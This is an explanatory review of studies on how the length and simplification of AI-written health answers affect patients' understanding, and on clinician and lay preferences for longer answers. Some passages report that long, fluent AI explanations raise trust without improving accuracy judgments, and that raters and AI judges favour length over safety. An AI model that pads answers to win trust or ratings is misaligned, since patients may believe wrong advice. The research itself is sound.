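No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to AI health answers of different lengths and then tested what they understood, so there is no direct evidence on whether the woman with the new tablet would learn most from 80, 300 or 900 words. Researchers have tested people on AI-written health text in other ways. In the largest of these trials, people understood medical passages better after an AI model had lengthened them.

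### The closest experiments on length

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared a wordy chatbot with a brief one. The study recruited 1,297 parents whose children had not had, or might not have had, the HPV vaccine, which prevents most cervical cancers. Two groups spent at least three minutes with a GPT-4o chatbot that encouraged them to vaccinate their children. One version wrote in the model's usual style and averaged 821 words per conversation. The researchers told the other to be conversational and write no more than three sentences at a time, and it averaged 373 words. A third group read 589 to 680 words of government material, and a fourth got no message.

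Parents then rated how likely they were to vaccinate their child. Compared with no message, the wordy chatbot raised the rating by 0.48 standard deviations, the brief one by 0.33 and the government material by 0.53. The confidence intervals for the two chatbots overlap a lot, so the gap between them could be due to chance. After 45 days, neither chatbot had a detectable effect on intentions. The trial is also weak evidence about understanding, because a parent can be persuaded without learning much, and a chatbot that writes more has room for more arguments.

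In *Effects of Information Length and Implementation Intentions on Adherence to Weight Management*, Ahmadyar, Szypula and colleagues (2025) varied length more directly, though not with AI answers. They gave 200 people in UK weight-management programmes advice on one habit, such as eating vegetables before the rest of a meal. The short version (70 to 100 words) focused on what to do, while the long version (600 to 700 words) explained more about why the habit works. Participants then reported in an app every day for two weeks whether they had followed the advice.

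| | 70–100 words | 600–700 words |
|---|---|---|
| Days on which people followed the advice | 74% | 69% |
| Ease of understanding, out of 100 | 93 | 90 |
| Ease of remembering, out of 100 | 83 | 74 |

Only the difference in ease of remembering was statistically significant, and it was self-reported. People given the long version had about three times the odds of correctly answering a multiple-choice question about why their habit was supposed to help, which is unsurprising because that version explained the reasons in more detail. The short version apparently didn't make people's behavior worse, but it left them knowing less about the reasons for it. That may be a good trade-off for "stand up slowly", but it is a worse one for the warning about salt substitutes, which is harder to apply without knowing the reason.

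Patients also need to notice when an answer is wrong. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 24 people judged whether GPT-5 had solved 15 reasoning problems correctly. The researchers had planted a false conclusion in seven of the answers. People spotted the error an estimated 54% of the time in medium-length answers, 25% in short ones and 31% in long ones. But all the answers had between 42 and 150 words, and the researchers sorted them into three length groups afterwards. Each group had just over two wrong answers on average, so one unusually obvious mistake could have produced the pattern.

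### Google's trial of simplified text

The largest comprehension trial of AI-written text is *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues, 2025), from Google. The researchers wanted a model that simplifies text without adding or losing information. One Gemini model rewrote passages, a second scored how easy they were to read, and a third checked whether each claim in the original was still in the rewrite. Another model then improved the instructions for the rewriting model, and the cycle ran 824 times.

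The researchers tested the simplified text on 4,563 adults, using 31 passages from six subject areas, including law, finance and biomedical papers from the PubMed database. Participants read the original passages, the simplified ones or both, then answered two five-option questions about each. Only some could look back at the text. The question writers had seen only the originals, so they could not tailor the questions to the simplified versions.

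When participants could look back at the text, those with simplified versions answered 48.2% of questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for those with the originals. Random guessing would give 20%. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the share of answers they knew rose from about 30% to 35%. The gain was much larger for the PubMed passages, at 14.6 percentage points (confidence interval 8.7 to 20.6). When participants couldn't look back, scores were up to about 9 points lower, but the overall gain was still about 4 points. Simplifying the text therefore helped people remember it as well as look things up, at least for the few minutes the test lasted.

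The simplified medical passages were longer than the originals. All five grew, by 30% overall:

| PubMed passage | Words in original | Words in simplified version |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid tests for malaria | 134 | 175 |
| Cells of the liver | 93 | 137 |
| A lung disease combining scarring and emphysema | 90 | 115 |
| Semaglutide and alcohol in rodents | 89 | 111 |
| Immune therapies for cancer | 89 | 108 |
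| Average | 99 | 129 |

Most of the extra words explain terms. Where the original mentions macrophages, for example, the simplified version adds that a macrophage is "a cell that eats up harmful things". The three largest gains, of 38, 28 and 28 points, were on questions about the lung, liver and semaglutide passages. So deleting definitions to shorten a health answer may remove its most useful words.

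Still, the result doesn't show that longer is better in general. The rewriting also replaced hard words and split up long sentences, and the trial did not test how much each change contributed. An extra 30 words take an average reader about eight seconds. The same proportional increase would add 270 words to a 900-word answer, which might take more of the reader's time than the extra explanation is worth. The original texts came from scientific papers, which probably had more room for improvement than typical chatbot answers. The participants were paid survey-takers with no particular reason to be interested in liver cells, so patients reading about their own illness might do better with either version.

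People's confidence didn't reliably reflect what they had learned. Simplified text significantly raised confidence in five of the six subjects. These included literature and biology, which Guidroz and colleagues don't list among the subjects with gains in correct answers. They conclude that researchers need to measure both confidence and correct answers.

*ReLay* (2026), a smaller study, tested 50 people on human-written plain-language summaries averaging 398 words and on AI summaries averaging 285 words, which came with a chatbot they could question. It reports that the interactive version improved comprehension. People who sent more messages did not gain significantly more, but the study can't separate the effect of the shorter text from that of the chatbot. Together with Google's trial, it suggests that AI rewriting can improve understanding whether the text gets longer or shorter.

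### Discharge letters and radiology reports

Patients leaving hospital often get a letter written mainly for other doctors. Bert, Rosset and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehension of an artificial intelligence-generated discharge letter versus a traditional discharge letter*, had GPT-4 rewrite an invented Italian discharge letter in simpler language with clearer organisation. They then ran two studies testing readers on the diagnosis, treatment, tests and follow-up, one with members of the public recruited through social media and the other with medical and nursing students.

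| | Public (341 people) | Students (791 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Words, original letter | 388 | 1,024 |
| Words, AI version | 365 | 814 |
| Readability index, original | 49.9 | 48.7 |
| Readability index, AI version | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| Median score, original | 2 out of 5 | 3 out of 6 |
| Median score, AI version | 4 out of 5 | 4 out of 6 |

The public's median score doubled although their letter was only 6% shorter. The students' scores rose less even though their letter lost 21% of its words, but the students also knew more to begin with. Cutting words is therefore unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The readability index, an Italian formula on which higher scores mean easier text, hardly changed in either study, so it did not reflect the improvement.

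Median scores rose most among people with no healthcare background, from 1 to 3.5, compared with 3 to 4 among people with a healthcare background. The AI version significantly improved every measure except readers' ability to identify the date of their follow-up appointment. A date is already short and plain, so simpler language may not help much, and readers who miss it probably need it in a more prominent place.

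The trial's main weakness is that nobody in it was reading about their own hospital stay. Bert and colleagues also assigned people by whether their age was odd or even, which is not true randomization, though it probably made no difference to how well people understood the letters. About a quarter of the public group did not finish the comprehension questions, in similar proportions for both letters. The AI letter's advantage would disappear only if nearly all the dropouts who were given it would have scored zero and nearly all those given the original would have scored full marks.

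Studies of radiology reports have mostly asked people whether they understood instead of testing them. Stephan (2025), in *Improving Patient Communication by Simplifying AI-Generated Dental Radiology Reports With ChatGPT*, randomly assigned 300 dental patients to one of three versions of an X-ray report and asked them to rate it on 11 statements. Patients rated the simplified versions as clearer. The sample size was based on an earlier study that tested patients' knowledge, but this study had no knowledge test. The paper also appears to describe its rating scale backwards. The questionnaire defined 5 as full agreement, but the paper treats an average of 1.5 for understanding the report without help as better than 3.1.

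In *Evaluating the Quality and Understandability of Radiology Report Summaries Generated by ChatGPT*, 26% of patients felt confident that they understood the original reports, while 98% felt confident that they understood the AI summaries. Radiologists judged that 83% of the summaries represented the original findings extremely or very well. A patient could have felt confident about one of the other 17% even if it had lost or changed something, and the survey could not have detected this.

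The review *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports* pooled 38 such studies, covering 12,922 simplified reports, but its main outcomes were still ratings and readability scores. Only 387 of the evaluators were lay people. *Large Language Model–Based Simplification of Digital Therapeutics Explanations* describes two randomized experiments on explanations of app-based treatments for insomnia and nicotine dependence, which also relied on people's own judgment of whether they had understood. These results help show whether patients like simplified text, but the Turin letters are much better evidence that patients understand it.

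### What gets lost when people consult a chatbot

In all these studies, the researchers chose the text. A patient who consults a chatbot must also decide what to ask and what to do with the reply. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this whole process in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and agreed on the right response to each from five choices, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

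Bean and colleagues, most of them at the University of Oxford, then recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Each person imagined being the patient in up to two scenarios, chose what to do and named the medical conditions that informed that choice. Three groups used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, as many times as they liked. A control group used whatever they normally used at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

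| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right response | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Person chose the right response | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

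The control group did about as well as the chatbot users at choosing a response and significantly better at naming a relevant condition, with 76% higher odds of doing so. Chatbot users did not get the relevant knowledge that the chatbots contained.

The first three rows show two drops in how often a relevant condition was named. On average, the models named one 95% of the time when they had the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation. This drop of 26 percentage points came before any correct suggestion reached the user. The larger drop, from 69% to under 34.5%, came after the models had made their suggestions. People left out about half of the correct suggestions they had been given, or more if some of their correct answers came from their own knowledge.

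The first loss had a lot to do with what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Someone with the gallstones scenario, for example, did not say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. In a scenario about bleeding around the brain, two people described almost the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the person who got the right advice had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly.

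Changing the length of an answer can't fix a missing symptom in most cases. But a long reply can make people miss the question that would have prompted them to mention it, as happened in the interviews at Google. Length may matter more to the second loss, between the chatbot's suggestions and people's final answers. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People listed an average of 1.3 in their final answers, of which 39% were correct, barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

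People can remember two or three conditions, so forgetting is probably not the main explanation. They seem to have had trouble judging which suggestion fitted. If so, a longer list would be more likely to include the right condition, but patients would be no more likely to pick it. Adding a sentence on how to tell the conditions apart might help more than adding another condition. But Bean and colleagues did not vary the length of the answers, so their study doesn't show whether shorter or longer ones would have worked better.

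The participants weren't ill, which could affect the results in either direction. Ethan Goh, who leads a Stanford University network that evaluates medical AI, said in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) that people may ask about made-up scenarios differently from how they ask about their own health. Someone with real gallstones knows where it hurts and doesn't have to find that detail in a page of text. But a frightened person in pain may describe symptoms less clearly than a calm volunteer.

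Newer models have replaced all three chatbots, and no one appears to have published a replication with current ones. A newer model might ask better questions, which would reduce the first loss. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but were unsure whether real users would benefit. Of the models they tested, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions without users, scoring 99%, but its users scored under 34.5%.

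### Simulated patients

Testing people is slow and expensive, so some researchers use a second AI model to play the patient. *DischargeSim* (Yao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of this kind, built from 49 real hospital discharge notes. One model plays a clinician who explains six topics, including medicines and the signs that mean the patient should return to hospital. GPT-4o mini plays a patient with high or low health literacy, an assigned level of education, and an anxious, neutral or evasive manner. After the conversation, it takes a multiple-choice exam that medical experts have checked.

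Yao and colleagues tested 18 models as the clinician. Exam scores ranged from 53% with Alibaba's tiny Qwen2.5 0.5B to 85% with GPT-5 mini, which also covered the discharge topics most completely. When the simulated patient had only a written summary, GPT-5 mini again came first, with 83%.

Qwen2.5 0.5B scored lowest for clarity of language, with an average of 1.5 from an AI judge, while the best models scored above 4. Yet the simulated patient it taught got more than half of the answers right, when guessing among three options would give only a third. A simulated patient may be able to work out some answers from general medical knowledge, even when told to act as if it has low health literacy. Testing it without a conversation would show how many.

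The more serious problem for judging length is that a language model doesn't get tired, skim or lose its place, so it can process a 900-word answer as thoroughly as an 80-word one. DischargeSim can hide parts of the medical record from the simulated patient to imitate poor memory, but that limits the information the patient starts with, not how much of the explanation it takes in. In the earlier formula, score = c × u, a simulated patient can measure c, the share of essential points that an answer contains, but it provides very little information about u, the share that a person takes in. A benchmark that relies on simulated patients will therefore tend to give higher scores to complete answers, however long they are.

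In the Oxford study, Bean and colleagues compared simulated users with real ones by having GPT-4o play the participants, using the same scenarios and chatbots. The simulated users named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and chose the right response 57% of the time. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either every simulated user chose the right response or none did, whereas people varied. The simulated users and the people also did well at naming conditions in different scenarios.

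Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patients may not capture how unpredictable real patients are. Their AI judge agreed with two clinicians about 80% of the time, which supports its ratings of the conversations but not the exam scores. Simulated patients are still useful for finding omissions cheaply. If a simulated patient can't tell from an answer when to call an ambulance, a real patient probably can't either, but a simulated patient's success doesn't show that a real patient would understand.

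### A trial that would measure the best length

The missing trial would not be difficult to run. For the woman taking lisinopril, it could work like this:

1. Pharmacists, doctors and patients agree on the essential points before anyone writes an answer.
2. Writers produce answers of about 80, 300 and 900 words. Each contains all six essential points, in the same words and the same order, at a similar reading grade.
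3. The researchers test everyone's health literacy and then randomly assign them to one of the three answers. A small extra group gets no answer, to show what people knew already.
4. Participants read for as long or as short a time as they like.
5. They take a closed-book test that asks them to choose actions as well as recall facts. One question might be what to do if their lips begin to swell.
6. Two weeks later they take the closed-book test again, followed by an open-book one.

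Because all three answers include every essential point, c = 1 for each, and any difference in scores comes from u. Real chatbots asked for 80 words may leave out some points. Researchers can measure c for those answers by checking them against the list, without testing anyone, then multiply it by u to estimate what patients would get from real answers of each length.

Step 4 differs from the consent-form trial by Emanuel and colleagues, who put a timer on each page to discourage skipping. A timer suits a test of whether people can understand a text, but a trial of length should allow skipping and record reading time, because skipping is one of the main ways a long answer might fail. The two-week delay matters because the woman may not need the warning about swelling on the day she reads it. An immediate quiz can strengthen memory, so half of the participants should take only the later quiz.

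The writers also have to decide whether to use the extra words to explain the six essential points or to add minor facts. The Google trial suggests that explanations help. A second 300-word answer would test this. One version would use its extra words for reasons and examples, and the other would cover rare side effects and how the drug works.

Tests of answer length also need to account for density. In the finance chats that Wang and colleagues analysed, dense replies were associated with more requests for clarification than sparse ones only when the replies were longer than roughly 150 to 200 words. If a similar pattern holds for health answers, which their data did not establish, comparing a dense 80-word answer with a dense 900-word one would give a misleading picture of the effect of length alone.

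Testing one answer about one tablet would not be enough. Google's medical result comes from five passages, and the reasoning experiment by Friedman and colleagues shows how easily a few items can produce a pattern. Testing about twenty health questions, each with its own essential points and set of answers, would show whether the best length is similar for a new prescription, a lab result and a sudden headache.

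The number of people depends on how small a difference the trial needs to detect. Researchers usually express it as d, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance, which statisticians call power. In planning their trial, Bert and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The last column of the table uses that figure for a test on the six essential points.

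| d | People in each group | Difference in essential points learned |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 174 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 392 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 0.15 |

A d of 0.2 is a sensible effect size to aim to detect. It means that ten patients would learn three more essential points in total, which is worthwhile if it requires only a change in how a chatbot writes. Earlier studies of length were too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. The weight-management trial had about 85 people per version in its main analysis, enough to detect a d of about 0.43. Emanuel and colleagues had about 111 per form, enough to detect 0.38.

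Comparing three lengths instead of two takes more people, because there are three pairs of groups to compare and each comparison could produce a false result by chance. With a standard correction for this, each group needs about 523 people, or about 1,570 in total. In the weight-management trial, 30% of participants didn't complete the follow-up survey. If the same share missed the later test, the researchers would have to enrol about 2,240 people.

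Testing whether length affects people with limited health literacy differently from everyone else requires the most participants. If half of the participants have limited health literacy, detecting a difference of 0.2 in the effect of length between the two halves takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of 0.2, or about 1,570 per group even with only two lengths. A smaller trial could start by recruiting only people with limited health literacy. They may have the most to lose from a badly chosen length, and 392 per group would be enough to compare two lengths for them. Google's trial recruited 4,563 people, so a company that runs a chatbot could run even the larger trial with two lengths.

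## What clinicians and lay raters prefer

Testing comprehension is slow, so researchers and companies more often ask people to rate answers or pick the better of two. Raters have usually preferred chatbots' answers to doctors' much shorter replies. When both answers come from chatbots and are already long, the preference for the longer one is smaller and may reflect better content. Ratings measure what people think of an answer, which may differ from what a patient would learn from it.

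### Early comparisons with doctors' replies

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) used 195 questions from a Reddit forum where verified doctors volunteer answers. The researchers put each question to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three health professionals judged each pair of replies without knowing which was the chatbot's. The doctors' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's averaged 211. The evaluators preferred the chatbot's reply in 78.6% of 585 judgments.

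This preference weakened when the doctors wrote more, to 71.4% against the longer half of their replies and 62.0% against the longest quarter. But the longest quarter started at only about 62 words, so most of these replies were probably still much shorter than the chatbot's. The study can't show which replies the evaluators would have preferred at equal length.

Raters can prefer an answer without thinking its information is better. In one example, someone had run into a metal bar and had a headache, a sore neck and a lump on the head. The doctor listed eight danger signs and said to rush to the emergency room if any developed within 24 hours. The chatbot explained concussion first, then listed eight signs and recommended rest. Each list had signs that the other lacked, such as weak limbs in the doctor's and seizures in the chatbot's. The three evaluators gave the doctor's reply a higher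 average score for quality of information (4.67 out of 5, against 4.33), but all of them preferred the chatbot's, which they found far more empathetic.

Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluators were also co-authors, that they may have mistaken length for empathy, and that patients might have judged the replies differently. Later studies therefore asked lay people. *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used 59 messages that patients had sent to clinicians at Stanford. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters, or about 42 words, and the AI replies about 1,470 characters, or 245 words. Thirty volunteers gave the clinicians' replies an average satisfaction score of 3.05 out of 5 and the AI replies 3.96.

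Among the clinicians' replies, an increase in length of one standard deviation, about 33 words, was associated with satisfaction 0.23 standard deviations higher. Among the AI replies, where one standard deviation was about 65 words, the association was 0.10 and not statistically significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that very short replies lower satisfaction. If so, lengthening a reply from 40 words to 75 may please readers more than lengthening one from 245 to 310.

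The evidence for that is weak, however. Each kind of reply received only about 200 ratings, so the difference between 0.23 and 0.10 could be due to chance. The clinicians' replies were shortest for questions about internal medicine, averaging 24 words. Extra words should have helped most there, but length had almost no association with satisfaction in those replies.

Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, surveyed 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University's health system. Members imagined sending a message about a refill, a side effect or a possible cancer on a scan, then saw one reply, written either by GPT-3.5 or by doctors. The AI replies tended to be longer and more detailed. They scored 0.30 points higher for satisfaction on a five-point scale and 0.43 points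 higher for making people feel cared for. The study used only one AI reply and one human reply for each topic, so a single unusually good or bad reply could have strongly affected the result.

The Duke researchers also varied what they told people about who wrote the reply. Satisfaction was 0.13 points lower when people thought the reply came from AI than from a person, regardless of who had actually written it. Ratings of the same text therefore partly reflect how people feel about its supposed author.

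*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* repeated the Reddit comparison with a large online sample. Participants again rated the chatbot's replies higher for quality and empathy, and also trusted them more. The researchers found that the chatbot's replies had more medical information, emotional support and structure, but less directive language. Less directive language could disadvantage patients, because many essential points are directions, such as "get emergency help if your tongue swells".

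High ratings also don't mean clinicians will use a reply as it stands. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and raters often judged them to be as good or better. But when health systems tried the drafts in practice, few clinicians used them, and nearly all drafts needed editing.

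### When experts preferred the shorter answer

Raters sometimes prefer the shorter answer. *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-3.5's answers with those of a drug information centre in Hannover, Germany, on 70 questions that clinicians had sent to the centre. The median answer was 77 words from the centre and 186 from GPT-3.5. Three doctors with one to 23 years of experience judged the answers without knowing who had written them. All three preferred the centre's answers overall and found factual errors more often in GPT-3.5's.

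| Comparison | Human replies | AI replies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayers and colleagues | 52 words | 211 words | Health professionals preferred the AI reply in 79% of judgments |
| Kim and colleagues | about 42 words | about 245 words | Lay raters were more satisfied with the AI replies |
| Krichevsky and colleagues | 77 words | 186 words | All three doctors preferred the human replies overall |

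The human answers in Hannover were much more careful than typical forum posts, because a team researched each one and a senior physician approved it. The definition of quality also included parsimony, meaning no irrelevant or redundant information. Both differences may have favoured the shorter answers. The questions came from professionals, and the doctors who judged the answers could recognise a wrong statement about a drug. A patient might not notice the errors.

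### Comparisons with newer models

All of those studies used models that are now old. In June 2026, OpenAI reported a comparison that gave physicians better conditions for writing their answers, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians compared these answers with those of several models, reviewing 3,500 responses in total. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy, communication and completeness. It also found that the model less often missed warning signs or failed to ask for information it needed.

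Rushed writing can't explain this result, though it might explain results from Reddit. But OpenAI doesn't report how long the answers were, so we can't tell whether the model's answers were better at the same length or contained more information. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* also found that AI answers were rated much more favourably than doctors' replies on Reddit. Over 90% of the ratings of Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were favourable in nine of ten areas, while at least 45% of the ratings of the doctors' replies were unfavourable in nine of ten.

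Larger datasets compare AI answers with each other, which removes the problem of very short human replies. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, analysed 26,804 choices between pairs of AI answers by more than 700 clinicians. The preferred answers tended to be longer. For 5,168 of these choices, the researchers also tested how well different qualities predicted which answer the clinician would choose, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect prediction:

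| Qualities used for the prediction | Fit |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.55 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.59 |
| All of these, plus refusals and advice to seek care | 0.73 |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface-level" features and conclude that these matter slightly more to clinicians than safety does. The label doesn't fit completeness, because leaving the warning about a swollen tongue out of an answer about lisinopril is dangerous. The analysis also groups completeness with length, so it can't show whether clinicians were choosing longer answers or more complete ones.

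In 46% of the choices, the clinician had rated the preferred answer no higher for harmlessness than the other one. They had rated it lower in only 4% of all choices. In the other 42%, they had rated the two answers equally harmless, so they had to choose on other grounds.

The longer answers also failed on accuracy about twice as often as the shorter ones (50% vs. 24%). Harder questions may lead to longer answers, so this doesn't show that writing more causes errors. Some questions asked the models to interpret heart tracings, which they did very badly.

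*MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who put their own questions to pairs of models. The preferred answers had a median of 4,386 characters (about 730 words), compared with 3,804 (about 630 words) for the others. This difference was significant, but once the researchers accounted for formatting and for which model had written the answer, length no longer predicted the choice, while bold text and lists still did.

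That adjustment may hide part of the effect of length. If a model always writes long answers and clinicians like them for their length, the analysis can attribute that preference to the model's general quality. Still, when clinicians gave reasons, about a third mentioned depth and detail and about a fifth mentioned accuracy. Only 153 of the 1,571 preferences came with a reason.

### What caregivers wanted from an answer

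The best evidence on what lay people like about an answer comes from *Factors Shaping Trust and Satisfaction With AI Medical Chatbots* (Huang, 2026), which asked 191 parents and other caregivers in the US to judge GPT-4o's answers to questions about children's infections. Each question had four answers, one each in a brief, formal, evidence-based and empathetic style. Each caregiver saw two answers to each of three questions and rated every answer on eight qualities and overall satisfaction, for a total of 1,146 evaluations.

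The table shows how much the odds of a higher overall rating rose with each extra point on one quality, after accounting for the other seven.

| Quality | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Usefulness, such as guiding next steps | 2.53 |
| Thoroughness, meaning detail and depth | 2.15 |
| Accuracy, as the caregiver perceived it | 1.81 |
| Readability and style | 1.75 |
| Credibility | 1.52 |
| Empathy | 1.48 |
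| Clarity | 1.45 |
| Comprehensiveness, meaning breadth | 1.05 |

Comprehensiveness was the only quality not significantly associated with satisfaction. Covering more topics apparently did little for satisfaction if the answer was no more useful or detailed. But caregivers may not have separated breadth from depth as clearly as they were defined, so the thoroughness ratings may include some of the effect of breadth. The analysis also used people's impressions instead of word counts, and someone who likes an answer may rate it highly on every quality.

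Asking people about length can be confusing because their complaints point in both directions. Of 415 negative written comments, 120 said an answer was too long or slow to get to the point, the most common complaint, and 116 said it lacked detail. Huang found that people who asked for detail usually wanted something specific: what to do next, when to seek help, where the information came from or why the advice made sense.

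A writer could satisfy many people in both groups by replacing general background with a sentence on which symptoms need urgent care. Caregivers asked for this kind of sentence, and a child's safety depends on that information, so their comments may be more useful to a writer than their scores. However, 72% of these caregivers had at least a bachelor's degree, and people with limited health literacy might ask for different things.

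### Longer explanations and confidence

A longer answer can also seem more reliable than it is. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this by varying the length of AI explanations in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In the main experiment on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions, each with an AI model's answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones had a median of 24 to 34. A third version, with a median of nine words, gave only the answer and the model's confidence level.

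People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and more confident still when the explanations were long. But they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that someone would rate a correct answer higher than an incorrect one was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word versions, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

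The wording of the answer helped more than its length. People were less confident when an explanation began with a statement of uncertainty. When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording matched the model's own estimate of its accuracy, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The experiment used general questions, not patients' questions about their own health, and even the long explanations were shorter than most chatbots' health answers. It also measured whether people trusted an answer, not whether they understood it. But the result suggests that if a chatbot gives the wrong dose, three sentences of fluent explanation may make the patient more likely to believe it. Ratings can't reveal this risk, and a company that chose the version people trusted most would then choose the longer one, whether the dose was right or wrong.

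### Why a rater differs from a patient

A clinician who rates an answer already knows most of what is in it. A pharmacist reading about lisinopril knows that it can raise potassium and only has to check that the answer includes this. This makes clinicians good at finding errors and omissions but poor at judging how hard the answer is for a patient to take in.

In the earlier invented example, patients scored 60% with the 80-word answer, 75% with the 300-word answer and 50% with the 900-word answer. A pharmacist who takes in everything each answer says would score 67%, 100% and 100%. The pharmacist would see nothing wrong with the 900-word answer and might prefer it for its extra detail, although patients learned the least from it.

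Lay raters are closer to patients, but they don't have to remember or use the answer either. They score it soon after reading, and forgetting the warning about ibuprofen won't harm them. Many raters also read more carefully than a patient might. Ayers and colleagues told their evaluators to read both replies in full, whereas a patient can stop after the first paragraph. Most lay raters didn't ask the question themselves, so they have to guess which details the person who asked it would need.

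Seeing two answers together also changes how raters judge them. If one answer warns about salt substitutes and the other doesn't, raters can spot the omission, while a patient who sees only the second answer can't tell that anything is missing. But comparing answers side by side may also make an adequate short answer look careless. The Duke participants saw one reply at a time and preferred the AI replies only slightly, though that study differed from the others in many other ways.

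Asking real patients for ratings would remove some of these differences but not the main problem, which is that people can misjudge their own understanding. In the 2026 consent-form trial, nearly everyone felt informed, whichever form they had read.

### Do raters prefer length or content?

Raters may prefer long answers because those contain facts that patients need. This explanation is convincing when the alternative is very short. In one of the Reddit examples, someone had splashed bleach in an eye. The doctor said that it sounded fine, that chemicals in the eye need flushing out and that Poison Control could help. The chatbot also said to rinse the eye for at least 15 minutes and get medical attention for significant pain, redness or changes in vision. All three evaluators reasonably preferred the chatbot's reply.

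Several other results suggest that raters don't reward length for its own sake. The German doctors chose shorter answers that had fewer errors. Length wasn't clearly associated with satisfaction among Stanford's AI replies, or with clinicians' choices in MedArena after the adjustments. The caregivers valued usefulness and often complained about long answers.

But content doesn't fully explain the preference for longer answers. In the head-injury example, the evaluators unanimously preferred the longer reply even though they had scored it lower for information. The explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that AI judges also tend to favour longer medical answers.

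Raters probably prefer 200 words to 50 mostly because a 50-word reply to a complicated question often leaves out something important. Missing content may explain less of their preference for 700 words over 600, since both answers have room for the essential points. Even if raters are right that the longer answer contains more of what patients need, that doesn't mean patients would take it in.

### Studies that could separate the two

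The simplest approach would be to reanalyse choices that clinicians have already made. Researchers could list the essential points for each question, count how many each answer contains, and test whether word count still predicts the preferred answer when the number of points is the same. This would separate length from completeness, which Elhassan and colleagues combined. Longer answers may also differ in tone, formatting and quality of explanation, so the result wouldn't be conclusive.

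An experiment could control those differences. For lisinopril, writers would produce a short answer with all six essential points, a long one with the same six plus some background, and a long one with only four of the six and more background. Raters would then compare them in pairs:

| Pair | If raters want essential points | If raters want length |
|---|---|---|
| Short with six points, long with six | No preference | Long |
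| Short with six points, long with four | Short | Long |
| Long with six points, long with four | Long with six | No preference |

The second pair is the most informative because the two explanations predict opposite choices. About 200 independent choices would give an 80% chance of detecting a 60–40 split. The researchers should spread those choices over many health questions so that the result doesn't depend on one badly written answer.

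Matching the length of human and AI replies would also make preference studies fairer. Nov, Singh and Mann (2023), in *Putting ChatGPT’s Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, asked ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human replies to ten patients' questions. They wanted to know whether people could tell the two apart, but the same method would suit a study of preferences. Such a study would need to match replies at more than one length, because a 50-word limit might cut the chatbot's most useful content, and doctors might write better answers with 200 words.

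To learn whether ratings predict understanding, researchers would have to measure both in the same people. They could do this in the trial of three lengths proposed earlier by asking patients to rate their answer before the closed-book test. An extra group could choose between two answers shown side by side, to show how much the comparison itself changes preferences. If patients learned the most from the length they rated highest, companies could use ratings as a cheap substitute for comprehension tests, at least for similar questions and readers.

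## How benchmarks and training reward length

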